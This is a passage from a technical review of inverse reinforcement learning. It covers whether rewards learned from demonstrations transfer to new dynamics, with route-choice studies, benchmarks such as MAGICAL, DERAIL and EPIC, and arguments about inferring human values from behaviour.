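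One remedy is to learn costs for consequences, such as tilting or getting stuck, and to predict those consequences with a model of each vehicle. Silver and colleagues considered this approach but doubted that a simulation could be accurate enough with noisy sensor data. Another remedy is to update the costs from experience. METAVerse, a system described in the 2026 paper on value functions, does this by measuring how hard the vehicle bounces. Its costs adapt to the new suspension but leave out preferences unrelated to bouncing, such as staying out of sight among the trees. New demonstrations with the new vehicle would capture both the effects of the suspension and these preferences, and Crusher's demonstrations took only a few hours to collect.

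## Do route preferences learned from drivers carry over to unseen roads?

Preferences learned from drivers carry over well to new trips on the same roads. There is much less evidence for roads missing from the data, because the main studies learned and tested their rewards on the same network. When Google applied rewards learned in one region to another, accuracy fell. In Shanghai, a policy cloned from 10,000 trips predicted routes to unseen destinations about as well as adversarial IRL did.

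### Roads as states and turns as actions

Ziebart and colleagues modeled Pittsburgh's roads as a network in which each state is a road segment and each action is a turn onto an adjoining segment. The network has more than 300,000 segments and 900,000 turns. A turn always leads to the same segment, so the dynamics are deterministic and the map fully specifies them. The destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and costs stop accumulating.

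Each road segment's penalty is a weighted sum of features that include its length, road type, speed category, number of lanes and the kind of turn. Suppose the weights learned from drivers are 1 per minute of driving and 0.5 per hard left turn. A new road that takes two minutes to drive then has a penalty of 2, or 2.5 after a hard left, even though no driver in the data has used it.

A policy stored as a table of how often drivers turned each way at each junction has no entry for a new road. The correct turn also depends on the destination, so the table needs separate entries for each one. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, notes that learning a policy directly typically multiplies the number of parameters by the number of states. Google's network has 200 million segments, so 360 million rewards would become about 7 × 10¹⁶ turn probabilities. But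 a neural network that takes the destination as an input doesn't need such a table.

If a bridge closes, a planner can remove it from the map and choose another route from the start. The memorized policy changes only at the bridge itself, because the junctions leading to it keep their old counts, so a driver following the policy would not learn of the closure until reaching the bridge.

A new destination barely changes the dynamics, since it only changes which state is absorbing. But it can change the best turn at almost every junction. A policy learned by behavioral cloning therefore has to take the destination into account even if the roads stay the same.

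### Memorized turns and learned costs in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They trained on 20% of the usable trips and tested on the other 7,403. The routes predicted by maximum-entropy IRL shared 78.8% of their distance with the drivers' routes, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for the fastest route.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper, compared learned costs with memorized turns. It used the same drivers but trained on 80% of the trips. The memorized policy in the table does not use the destination when it predicts a single turn. For a whole route, it selects the most probable sequence of turns that reaches the destination.

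| Method | Correct next turns | Route distance matched | Routes matched over at least 90% of their distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized turns | 85.8% | 62.4% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | Not reported | 72.5% | 44.0% |
| Learned costs | 93.2% | 82.6% | 61.0% |

Choosing the fastest route beat the memorized turns without learning anything from the drivers. It also accounts for half of the 20-point advantage in distance matched that learned costs had over the memorized turns. As in the unseen houses, much of the advantage over copying came from having a map and a reasonable objective, and the rest came from a better reward.

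Adding the driver's destination to the memorized policy made its turn predictions less accurate. Accuracy fell to 83.5% when Ziebart and colleagues divided the city into a 10 × 10 grid of possible destinations, and to 59.3% with 4 million grid cells. Random guessing scored 46.4%. A finer grid leaves fewer earlier trips from any given junction to the same cell. The memorized policy is a weak form of behavioral cloning because it can't use data from one junction to predict turns at a similar one.

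The learned costs did better in this paper than in the first (82.6% against 78.8%), although the fastest route scored almost the same in both. The second model trained on a share of the trips that was four times as large. It also used traffic and time of day, and had a separate weight for every road segment. The results don't show which of these differences helped.

Both papers tested their models on held-out trips over the same road network. The training data probably covered many of the test roads and may have included some of the same trips. Ziebart and colleagues argue that learned costs generalize to places a driver has never visited, but they don't report a separate score for such places. Their second model also used live reports of closures and other traffic conditions, the time of day and the day of the week. Together, these inputs raised turn accuracy from 91.0% to 93.2%, but how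 much the closure reports contributed is unknown.

### The planner behind Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The trips came from a two-week period, which they split by date, so the test used the same road network a few days later. They did not include a cloned policy.

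For driving worldwide, routes planned with the learned reward matched 49.6% of the trips exactly, compared with 42.8% for fastest-route planning with hand-tuned penalties. All the trips came from people using Google's navigation. Many of these people were probably following a route it suggested, so the reward may partly reproduce the old system's routing.

Maximum margin planning is quick to train because it needs only the best route, which Dijkstra's algorithm finds. Maximum-entropy IRL weighs every route, so it has to update the value of each segment repeatedly, working backward from the destination:

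v(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, s') + v(s')),

where the sum covers the segments s' that a driver can enter from s.

Barnes and colleagues combine the two in receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), which allows for random choices over the first H turns and then assumes that the driver takes the best remaining route. With H = 0, RHIP is maximum margin planning without the margin. With H = 1 it is a form of Bayesian IRL, and with no limit on H it is maximum-entropy IRL.

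In tests across nine metropolitan areas, using the most detailed reward, these three versions reproduced 46.8%, 49.9% and 50.1% of driving trips. RHIP reproduced 50.3% at its best horizon. Most of the improvement therefore came from allowing for randomness in one turn. RHIP produced the most accurate routes with a horizon of 10, and trained 70% faster with that horizon than maximum-entropy IRL did.

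The horizon can also affect whether the reward transfers. Ziebart and colleagues describe a map with three equally good routes from A to B. One is a direct road, and the other two share a road that later forks. A model with H = 1 compares only the first turns, so it gives the direct road a probability of 50% and each of the other routes 25%. If real drivers used the three routes equally, this model could fit them only by lowering the direct road's reward by log 2, or about 0.69. That penalty would come from the shape of the map, so it would be wrong if the fork disappeared.

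Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this error if drivers weigh every route. Barnes and colleagues suspect that people instead compare routes in detail only up to some horizon and estimate roughly beyond it. An intermediate H would then describe drivers better, which might explain its slightly higher accuracy.

A finite horizon also prevents a training failure in which the total weight of all routes becomes infinite. Maximum-entropy IRL weights each route by e^(−cost), so long routes get less weight than short ones, but there are many more of them. If each segment led to three others and every move had a cost of c, the total would be finite only when 3e^(−c) is below 1, or c is above about 1.1. Barnes and colleagues saw training become unstable when costs came close to zero.

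### Weights for individual segments

Barnes and colleagues tried both rewards that depend only on general features, such as travel time, road type and surface, and rewards with a separate weight for every connection between road segments. The table gives the percentage of driving trips in the nine metropolitan areas that each reward reproduced exactly. All the learned rewards were trained with RHIP, starting from the hand-tuned reward. The parameter counts are for the worldwide models.

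| Reward | Learned parameters | Trips reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | None | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | None | 42.7% |
| Linear function of features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Separate weights | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate weights | 360 million | 50.3% |

The neural network on its own gained 3.5 points over the hand-tuned reward. Adding the separate weights raised the gain to 7.6 points. Only the network can apply to a new road or another city, because each separate weight belongs to one place. Barnes and colleagues reject training in a small region and using the reward worldwide, partly because that would rule out their most accurate reward.

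Some of these weights correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it has a gate, so the planner sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. The learner gave the road a large positive weight, which canceled the false penalty. In Spokane, the map showed a stretch of road as open to traffic even though flexible posts blocked it, and the learner gave it a large negative weight.

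These weights are useful because they contain facts about the source environment, but this also means they are entangled with that environment. If the owner in Nottingham started locking the gate, the positive weight would keep sending drivers there until the map changed or the learner saw new trips. Barnes and colleagues found a similar road in Syracuse that is sometimes closed, so no fixed weight can be right both when it is open and when it is closed.

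Closing a road elsewhere in the city does less harm, because the weights on the open roads stay the same. Even potential shaping wouldn't change the planner's choice of route, since its terms still cancel along every remaining route.

However, shaping can make the planner wrongly reject a new road. Suppose the existing route from A to B has a true cost of 10, but shaping has added 5 to its reward, so its learned cost is 5. A new road with a true cost of 8 has no weight of its own and therefore no shaping. Its cost stays at 8, so the planner keeps to the old route. Google's penalty on large weights should limit this error. Ziebart and colleagues also penalized large weights in their second model, to keep it from fitting the training trips too closely.

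### Unseen destinations in Shanghai

Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, compared BC, GAIL and a version of AIRL on 24,470 taxi trips in a part of Shanghai with 712 road segments. In one test, they withheld some destinations from training but kept the road network the same.

The cloned policy had much better inputs than the one that memorized turns in Pittsburgh. For the current segment and each possible next one, it received the shortest distance to the destination and the number of turns and types of road on the shortest path. A route-finding algorithm computed these from the map, so much of the planning was done before the policy made its choice. A policy that learned to reduce the remaining distance could therefore head for a destination it had never seen.

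With 100 or 1,000 training trips, BC did much worse than the other methods on unseen destinations. With 10,000, it did about as well as AIRL, the best method overall. When the test could include destinations from the training trips, AIRL did better than both BC and GAIL on every measure.

Zhao and Liang predicted routes with the policy that AIRL had trained alongside its reward. Both methods therefore used a finished policy, so the comparison with AIRL doesn't test re-optimization. During training, AIRL's policy also generated routes between random origins and destinations, though Zhao and Liang don't say whether these included the withheld destinations. This extra training may explain much of AIRL's advantage when demonstrations were scarce, whether or not its reward was accurate.

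A more relevant comparison is with recursive logit, a method from transport economics. Like maximum-entropy IRL, it learns a linear reward for each move, then solves for the value of every segment given the destination. On unseen destinations, BC did worse than recursive logit with 100 or 1,000 trips but, judging by how closely BC matched AIRL, better with 10,000. A flexible policy can make use of far more demonstrations than the few a simple reward needs. Recursive logit's reward used only the length and type of each segment and the direction of the turn, so the method might have stayed ahead at 10,000 trips with a richer reward.

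AIRL itself depended on the precomputed distances. Its standard version often produced routes with loops. With 10,000 training trips, removing the destination features raised its edit distance from 0.228 to 0.829. Edit distance is the number of segments one must insert, delete or replace to turn the predicted route into a real one, divided by the real route's length.

The distance to the destination also had the largest effect on AIRL's learned reward. Zhao and Liang suggest that drivers may choose differently when they are close to their destination. But this distance is also a large part of a segment's long-run value, which AIRL's shaping term is meant to capture. Because the learned reward could depend on the action, AIRL was not guaranteed to separate the reward from the long-run value.

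### Closed roads and other cities

In one small example, Zhao and Liang closed a segment on a route that taxis had used, recomputed the distances and other features, and ran the models without retraining them. They considered AIRL's new routes reasonable but could not score them, because they had no real trips made during such a closure. The example also doesn't show an advantage for IRL, because a cloned policy would get information about the closure from the recomputed features too.

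Barnes and colleagues at Google trained a separate reward for each region and applied it to the others. Accuracy dropped, which they attribute to local preferences. Their worldwide system uses each reward only in its own region, so its overall accuracy doesn't depend on how well the rewards transfer.

We can't infer from the drop how well a reward would transfer if only the roads changed, because the drivers were different too. People in Cairo may have different priorities from people in Cologne, in which case even a perfectly recovered reward from one city would do badly in the other. The test also didn't include a cloned policy, so we can't tell whether one would have lost more or less accuracy.

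Some apparent preferences also depend on local dynamics. In Shanghai, AIRL learned a larger penalty for left turns than for right turns. Zhao and Liang explain that left turns usually involve a longer wait where traffic drives on the right. In Manchester, where traffic drives on the left, right turns cross oncoming traffic. A reward from Shanghai would penalize the wrong turn more heavily there, even if drivers in both cities simply disliked waiting.

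A reward based on waiting time would avoid this problem, but it needs accurate times for the new conditions. Google's reward used fixed travel-time estimates from past traffic. If a bridge closed, its traffic would move to the other bridges and slow them down. Even if drivers cared about delay as much as before, a planner using the old travel times would send too many of them to the same bridge.

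## Which benchmarks test reward transfer, and is the test fair to the copied policy?

Researchers usually build their own transfer tests, for example by moving a wall in a maze or disabling an ant's legs, so scores are hard to compare across studies. Of three public test suites for imitation and reward learning, only MAGICAL changes the dynamics between the demonstrations and the test, and its original experiments tested finished policies, not re-optimized rewards. Most transfer experiments also let the re-optimized policy practice in the target environment, or plan with a model of it, while the copied policy runs unchanged. This comparison shows what each method can achieve, but it doesn't separate the effect of the recovered reward from the effect of the practice.

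### MAGICAL: one kind of change at a time

In *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) object that tasks that use altered versions of standard robots, such as the disabled ant, tend to have trivial goals like running forward. Their eight tasks take place in a two-dimensional workspace, where a robot with a gripper pushes colored blocks. One task is to gather every block that matches a region's color into that region, and another is to arrange all the blocks in a line.

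People demonstrate each task from one fixed arrangement, and the tests randomize one aspect of the scene. The learners see camera images and get ten demonstrations per task. A perfect demonstrator scores 1, and a robot that does nothing scores 0. The second row below averages the scores that Toyer and colleagues report for each task.

| What changes | BC | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.64 | 0.72 |
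| Friction and motor strength | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Block shapes | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Colors | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Positions | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The copied policies performed only slightly worse under the new physics, but the change was deliberately subtle. A policy that observes the block can also correct for a weak motor by pushing for longer. A much larger change in friction might have produced a clear difference in performance between the learners.

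The drop in the last row comes from unfamiliar starting states, not from changed dynamics. In MAGICAL, the state includes the position of every object, so rearranging the blocks changes only where the episode starts. A push has the same effect as before, and a perfect copy of the demonstrator's whole policy would score as well as the demonstrator. On the seven tasks with a position test, BC's score fell from about 0.59 to 0.14 because it had learned almost nothing about unfamiliar states from ten demonstrations. In one task, the robot drove along much the same forward arc wherever it started.

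Transfer depended heavily on the learner's inputs. When the task was to drive into a region, GAIL scored 0.71 in new positions with a camera centered on the robot and 0.08 with a camera fixed on the workspace. With the robot-centered camera, the policy turned until the region was in the middle of the image and then drove forward, which works from almost anywhere. When the region's color changed instead of its position, the fixed camera scored 0.95 and the robot-centered camera 0.40. As in the blocks world, a copied policy can transfer if its inputs make new states resemble those it was trained on.

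Researchers could also use the suite to test a learned reward, but Toyer and colleagues only ran trained policies. They tried apprenticeship learning, an early form of IRL, but even in an unchanged environment it scored 0.51 on driving into a region and zero on every other task. A better IRL method might still struggle, because its reward network would have to score arrangements that appear in none of the ten demonstrations.

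### Why episodes should have a fixed length

Standard simulators often end an episode as soon as the robot falls over, which can make an uninformative reward look like a good one. GAIL's reward, for example, is −log D, where D is the estimated probability that a step came from the learner, so it is always positive. If the classifier that estimates D has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 everywhere, each step earns about 0.693. A hopping robot that stays up for 1,000 steps then collects about 693, and one that falls after 100 steps collects about 69. Training on this constant reward teaches the robot to stay upright, even though the reward contains no information from the demonstrations.

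The bias can also favor ending the episode early. An equally natural reward is log(1 − D), the logarithm of the probability that the step came from the expert. It is always negative, so the robot gets the highest total reward by falling at once.

Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, found both biases in practice. In their test, an agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or end the episode early. Each step earns a reward of +1 in one version and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the +1 version and did worse than random in the −1 version. A third implementation had the opposite results.

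Early termination is a particular problem for transfer tests because AIRL recovers a state-only reward only up to an added constant. If a fall ends the episode, that constant can determine whether re-optimization favors staying upright, so two equally accurate rewards could get very different scores.

The seals environments avoid this problem by turning off early termination for the hopper, the walker and the ant. They also always include the robot's position in its observations. In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) used these environments to benchmark the software library of the same name, which contains BC, GAIL, AIRL and four other algorithms. They trained and tested each learner in the same environment, so the scores are a baseline for transfer tests but don't measure transfer themselves.

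BC closed between 84% and 99% of the gap between a random policy and the expert on five simulated robots. AIRL got within 10% of the expert on three of them, but closed only 28% of the gap on the walker and 9% on the ant. This ant differs from the customized one in the original AIRL experiments. Still, someone who moved the reward from this run to a disabled ant would learn nothing about transfer, because the reward came from a failed imitation. The library lets researchers check whether imitation succeeded before they test transfer. They can also replace the RL algorithm without rewriting the rest, which makes it easier to find out whether a poor score comes from the reward or from the algorithm optimizing it.

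### What small diagnostic tasks can detect

The early-termination tests belong to DERAIL, a suite of ten small tasks that each isolate one possible fault. Freire and colleagues mention that such a suite might test robustness to new dynamics, but none of their tasks changes the transition probabilities. Two of the tasks do detect faults that matter for transfer.

In one benchmark, an agent chooses between a safe two-step path to a goal worth 1 and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a state worth −100. The original maximum-entropy IRL did poorly because its formula treats reaching the goal through the shortcut as an outcome the demonstrator could have chosen. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which accounts for random outcomes, did well. A learner that fails this task would be a poor choice for any source environment where actions have random outcomes.

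The other task changes the starting point. The agent makes two choices between left and right and ends at one of four leaves, worth 1, −1, −1 and 2 from left to right. The expert starts at the root and goes right twice to reach the 2. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where left leads to 1 and right leads to −1. State-action rewards did worse than random because the expert only ever went right, so the rewards favored that action everywhere. State-only rewards did about as well as guessing, since no demonstration had visited either leaf. A learner that could query which of two trajectories was better solved the task easily.

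DERAIL's results also show that two implementations of the same method can perform very differently. On a curve-tracing task, one implementation of AIRL came close to the expert, while another did worse than random. Freire and colleagues mostly used default settings, so tuning might have narrowed the gap. Without tuning, a difference in score between AIRL and BC can easily come from the implementations rather than the methods.

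### EPIC: comparing rewards directly

A policy trained on a good reward can still fail, and a policy can succeed with a reward that would lead to bad behavior elsewhere. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which measures the distance between two rewards without training a policy.

The first step removes potential shaping. EPIC replaces each reward R with

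C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

where the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently at random. If someone has raised the potential of s', the first term goes up by γ times that amount and the second goes down by the same amount, and the other terms cancel similarly. Two rewards that differ only by shaping therefore become identical.

The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen sample of transitions, the coverage distribution. The distance is

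D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Because correlation ignores scale, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance.

In one 3 × 3 grid, two rewards have the same best route on a dry floor, where every move succeeds. On a slippery floor, the agent can slip over a cliff, which is worth −4 under one of the rewards, so under that reward it should take a detour that lowers its total by 1. The two rewards would score equally well in a test on the dry floor, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27.

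Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the loss under new dynamics. A policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a suboptimality of at most

16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K is large if an optimal policy often makes transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. With 20 states, five actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 2,000. If γ is 0.9, the bound is then 320,000‖R‖D. It guarantees that the loss disappears as the distance goes to zero, but it says little about distances that real learners achieve.

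### How well did EPIC predict returns after a change?

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in the maze with the moved wall. They learned rewards in the original maze, then trained new policies on each reward in both mazes, with nine seeds. Two of the learners used more direct information than demonstrations. One used labels giving the true reward, and the other used comparisons between pairs of trajectories. "Mirage" is a hand-made reward that equals the true one except near a false goal on the far side of the wall. The coverage distribution mixed random and expert behavior.

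| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, original maze | Return, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.06 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state-action | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separated the good rewards from the bad ones in both mazes, but it did not rank them well within each group. The reward learned from comparisons did best after the wall moved, even better than the true reward. These results are encouraging, but five imperfect rewards and one changed maze are too few to calibrate the distance against performance.

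The result also depends on which states the sample covers. Mirage's distance was 0.00005 when the sample came only from the expert, which never goes near the false goal, and 0.017 when it came from random behavior, which rarely finds it. Both distances were low enough that someone relying on them would have approved Mirage, even though it sends the robot to the wrong place.

The AIRL rows show another failed replication. In the original study of this maze, state-only AIRL came close to the oracle. Here its reward could not train a new policy even in the maze where AIRL had learned it, although the policy trained alongside the reward scored a respectable −5.43. Entanglement with the source dynamics can't be the main cause, since the dynamics in that maze were unchanged. Testing only in the moved maze would have made this look like a transfer failure.

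### DARD and impossible transitions

EPIC's first step pairs up states at random, so it needs the reward for moves that can't happen, such as a household robot teleporting across a room. Gleave and colleagues did this on purpose, since a move that is impossible now may become possible later. But a learned reward has no data about such moves, and its network may output almost anything. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore propose a second distance, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance). It uses the same correlation but converts the rewards differently:

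C(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

A model of the environment now supplies S', a state that can follow s, and S'', a state that can follow s'. Shaping still cancels, but nearly all the moves are now physically possible.

On a simulated robot arm, a policy trained on a reward learned from labels scored 82.3, close to the 82.4 achieved with the true reward. A policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons scored 32.8. DARD and EPIC both measure the distance between a learned reward and the true one. On a sample of random actions, DARD correctly rated the reward learned from labels as closer to the true reward (0.050 against 0.064), while EPIC rated it as farther away (0.182 against 0.165).

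These main experiments don't include a changed environment, and Wulfe and colleagues say that DARD assumes the dynamics stay similar. In the two-action example, the misleading reward of −5 for "R, arriving at G" applies to a move that can't happen until the engineer swaps the controls, so DARD would give a distance of zero with a model of the source environment. EPIC can detect the fault if its coverage includes that move. A user who knows the target environment could also compute DARD with a model of its transitions, which would include the move.

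DARD also works poorly as a benchmark score when all the moves available from a state earn almost the same reward, because small errors then dominate the correlation. Wulfe and colleagues' example is the maze that Gleave and colleagues used.

Both distances also require the true reward, or a good substitute for it. A copied policy has no separate reward to measure, so neither distance can show whether copying or re-optimizing would do better.

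### What the copied policy doesn't get

The re-optimized policy may learn about the target environment by trial and error, as in the maze and ant experiments, or its planner may get the transition probabilities or a map. The copied policy has only what it learned in the source environment.

Whether the test is fair to the copied policy depends on whether the robot would have time to practice after the change. Suppose a factory fits a robot with a new arm a week before production restarts. A robot with a recovered reward can spend that week practicing, while one with only a copied policy has no measure of success to practice toward. The comparison should include this practice, because it is a benefit of having a reward. But if production must restart within the hour, a score that required a million practice steps is irrelevant.

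The extra access to the target environment is a problem when researchers use the performance gap to measure how good the recovered reward is. An imitator can use practice there too, by learning to reproduce the expert's states with the new arm. It is therefore fairer to compare the reward with an imitator that also trains in the target environment. The half-gravity experiment included such an imitator, GAIL, but not a re-optimized reward.

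A simple improvement would be to plot return against the amount of practice in the target environment. The copied policy would appear at zero steps, and the plot would show how much practice an agent trained on the learned reward needs to overtake it. In the unseen houses, the agent without a map never overtook the copied policy.

### Controls that would separate reward from practice

Each control in the table rules out one explanation for a difference between the two methods. The last column lists studies that used that control or a similar one.

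| Control | What it isolates | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Run the expert's own policy unchanged | Loss from the new dynamics, without copying errors | Piot and colleagues; *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* |
| Re-optimize the reward in the source first | Whether the reward can train a new policy at all | *f-IRL*; Gleave and colleagues (EPIC) |
| Train an oracle on the true reward | Whether the RL algorithm can solve the target | Fu and colleagues; Qureshi and colleagues; Arnob; Zhang and colleagues; Gleave and colleagues (EPIC) |
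| Fine-tune the cloned policy | The effect of a better starting point | Munzer and colleagues; Arnob, with AIRL's policy |
| Give imitators demonstrations from varied dynamics | The effect of varied data | Villin and colleagues; Gui and colleagues |
| Give both methods equal interaction with the target | The effect of practice | Fu and colleagues, but only between two AIRL rewards |
| Train on a random or constant reward | What practice achieves without information about the task | Closest: Mirage, a deliberately wrong reward |
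| Use several RL algorithms | How far the result depends on the optimizer | Zhang and colleagues; Fu and colleagues, in the unseen houses |

Fine-tuning needs a training signal. If that signal is the recovered reward, the experiment tests re-optimization from a good starting point. Munzer and colleagues did nearly this in their test with the immovable block. Alternatively, a few demonstrations in the target environment could let the cloned policy adapt without any reward, and the experimenter could count how many were used.

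A random-reward control matters most where episodes can end early. If a disabled hopper trained on a constant positive reward stays up nearly as long as one trained on the recovered reward, the demonstrations contributed little. In a maze with fixed-length episodes, the same control should score badly, and any improvement over it would come from the content of the recovered reward.

The oracle also needs checking, because a policy trained on the true reward isn't always the best that training can produce. In the maze with the moved wall, a policy trained on the reward learned from comparisons beat it. Wulfe and colleagues had a similar result in a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls. Training on the true reward gave a return of 9.6, while adding a shaping term based on the distance to the goal gave 12.0. Shaping can make the best policy easier to find. A mediocre recovered reward looks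 nearly perfect when compared with a weak oracle. An oracle trained with helpful shaping would be a more demanding standard, and in small environments exact planning removes the problem.

The 2026 tests by Villin and colleagues have many of the features a benchmark for reward transfer would need, including imitation baselines and a large number of unseen environments. But they favor IRL in one respect, because the method assumes the learner knows how random the demonstrator's choices are. Nobody knows this about a human demonstrator. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantees still hold, but with an added error that grows with the demonstrator's suboptimality.

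The tests also lack a version of BC trained on all ten source environments. Like the cloned policy in the unseen houses, this version might do badly because its inputs don't identify the environment. Adding a short history of recent states and actions might let it infer the environment, and would make for a stronger test of whether the reward is needed.

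## What do these results imply for learning human values that hold in new circumstances?

The transfer experiments only weakly support the idea that a machine could learn human values from behavior and apply them in new circumstances. A recovered reward can remain useful when the agent's body or the map changes, but in the clearest cases the experimenters had chosen the true reward themselves and trained the demonstrator to pursue it. With people, an observer has to work out both what they want and how well they pursue it, and misjudging how well they pursue it can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want.

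Stuart Russell, who defined IRL with Andrew Ng, makes the best-known case for learning values this way. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) lists three principles from his book *Human Compatible*: a machine's only objective should be to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behavior. According to a reader's summary, *Can we align AI by having it learn human preferences?*, Russell uses "preference" to mean whatever a person would choose from a set of options.

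Rohin Shah's sequence of essays, *Value Learning*, examines the most demanding version of this plan, "ambitious value learning", which aims to give an AI the correct utility function. Because that is so difficult, Shah then asks whether an AI needs a utility function at all.

The argument from reward transfer to human values has four steps:

1. People act on something like a reward function.
2. An observer can recover that reward from their behavior.
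3. The reward stays the same when circumstances change.
4. A machine that optimizes the recovered reward in new circumstances will therefore serve people better than one that copies what they used to do.

### What the simulators supplied

In most of the simulated experiments, the first step was true by design, because researchers picked a reward and trained an expert on it. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who has worked with Russell on value alignment, says that IRL builds an "agent-based assumption" into the modeling of behavior, and that this affects how the model generalizes to new environments. The assumption helped with the disabled ant because the expert was an agent trained to run forward.

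Human preferences can be inconsistent. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. In another, the order of the questions changed how people judged their own values. A reward function that included all such effects might predict behavior well, but few people would want a machine to optimize it.

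The simulated learners also received the right features. The ant's state included the variables that determine how fast it runs, and the tiled room's features distinguished rug from bare floor. Human values may depend on whether someone consented or was misled, which no sensor measures directly. A learner without the right feature will use whatever correlates with it in the source environment. Similarly, the reward learned from Shanghai's taxis penalized left turns, though drivers may only have disliked waiting.

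Re-optimizing for a recovered reward requires either a model of the new circumstances or a lot of practice in them. In the unseen houses, the recovered reward lost its advantage when the agent had no map. A machine can't try a new hospital policy on patients a million times, and a simulator of how patients and doctors would respond would have errors.

The experimenters could also score every policy by the true reward. When the subjects are people, such as the taxi drivers, researchers can only check whether a machine's choices match theirs. This check can't establish the fourth step, because a machine that found a better route than the driver's would get a lower score for it.

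### Can behavior separate values from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

Suppose the owner of the tiled room always takes the detour. Several explanations fit:

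- The owner dislikes the rug and plans well.
- The owner likes the rug but plans perfectly badly, always choosing the worse of the two routes.
- The owner has no preferences and takes the detour regardless.
- The owner wants only to make these particular moves, each of which gives a reward of 1, while any other move gives 0.

For any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behavior alone can't rule out any reward. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible state, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

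Under the fourth explanation, IRL is equivalent to behavioral cloning, because an agent that optimizes that explanation's reward repeats the observed moves whatever the dynamics, just as an agent that optimizes log π does.

Preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish a reward from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the person's policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The third and fourth explanations add only a few lines of code to the policy, which makes them about as short as possible. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so the two are almost equally simple.

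Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the false ones. It has to specify, for example, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay for chocolate, and why they have less effect on what that person will pay for wine. The whole argument also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since the true explanation could be very short in a language invented for that purpose. The confusion between a reward and its opposite is the stronger result because it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

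If every reward remains possible, no policy can guarantee a small loss. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that any policy will, under some reward, lose at least half as much as the worst policy could. For a single choice between two actions with rewards between −1 and 1, picking the wrong one can lose 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, the lowest limit any policy can guarantee. The theorem applies to every policy, so it gives no reason to copy people instead of learning their values.

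Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add "normative assumptions" about people's rewards or planners, which observation can't supply. For example, assuming people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the rug lover who always plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann think people must already share such assumptions, since people often agree about one another's motives.

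### What if the model of human behavior is slightly wrong?

Standard IRL makes the strong assumption that people choose the best action or make mistakes in a simple random pattern. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how far the recovered reward can be from the truth when this assumption is nearly right. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

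Some errors do no harm. If the learner misjudges only how random a person's choices are, it recovers the reward on the wrong scale, but that reward still ranks policies in the same order.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a more favorable result for the Boltzmann-rational model, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its long-run value. If the person takes the best action more often than any other in every state, the recovered reward has the right optimal policies in the source environment, whatever pattern the person's mistakes follow. The guarantee does not hold in any state where the person usually chooses badly, as someone with a strong bias might. It also covers only the environment where the person was observed.

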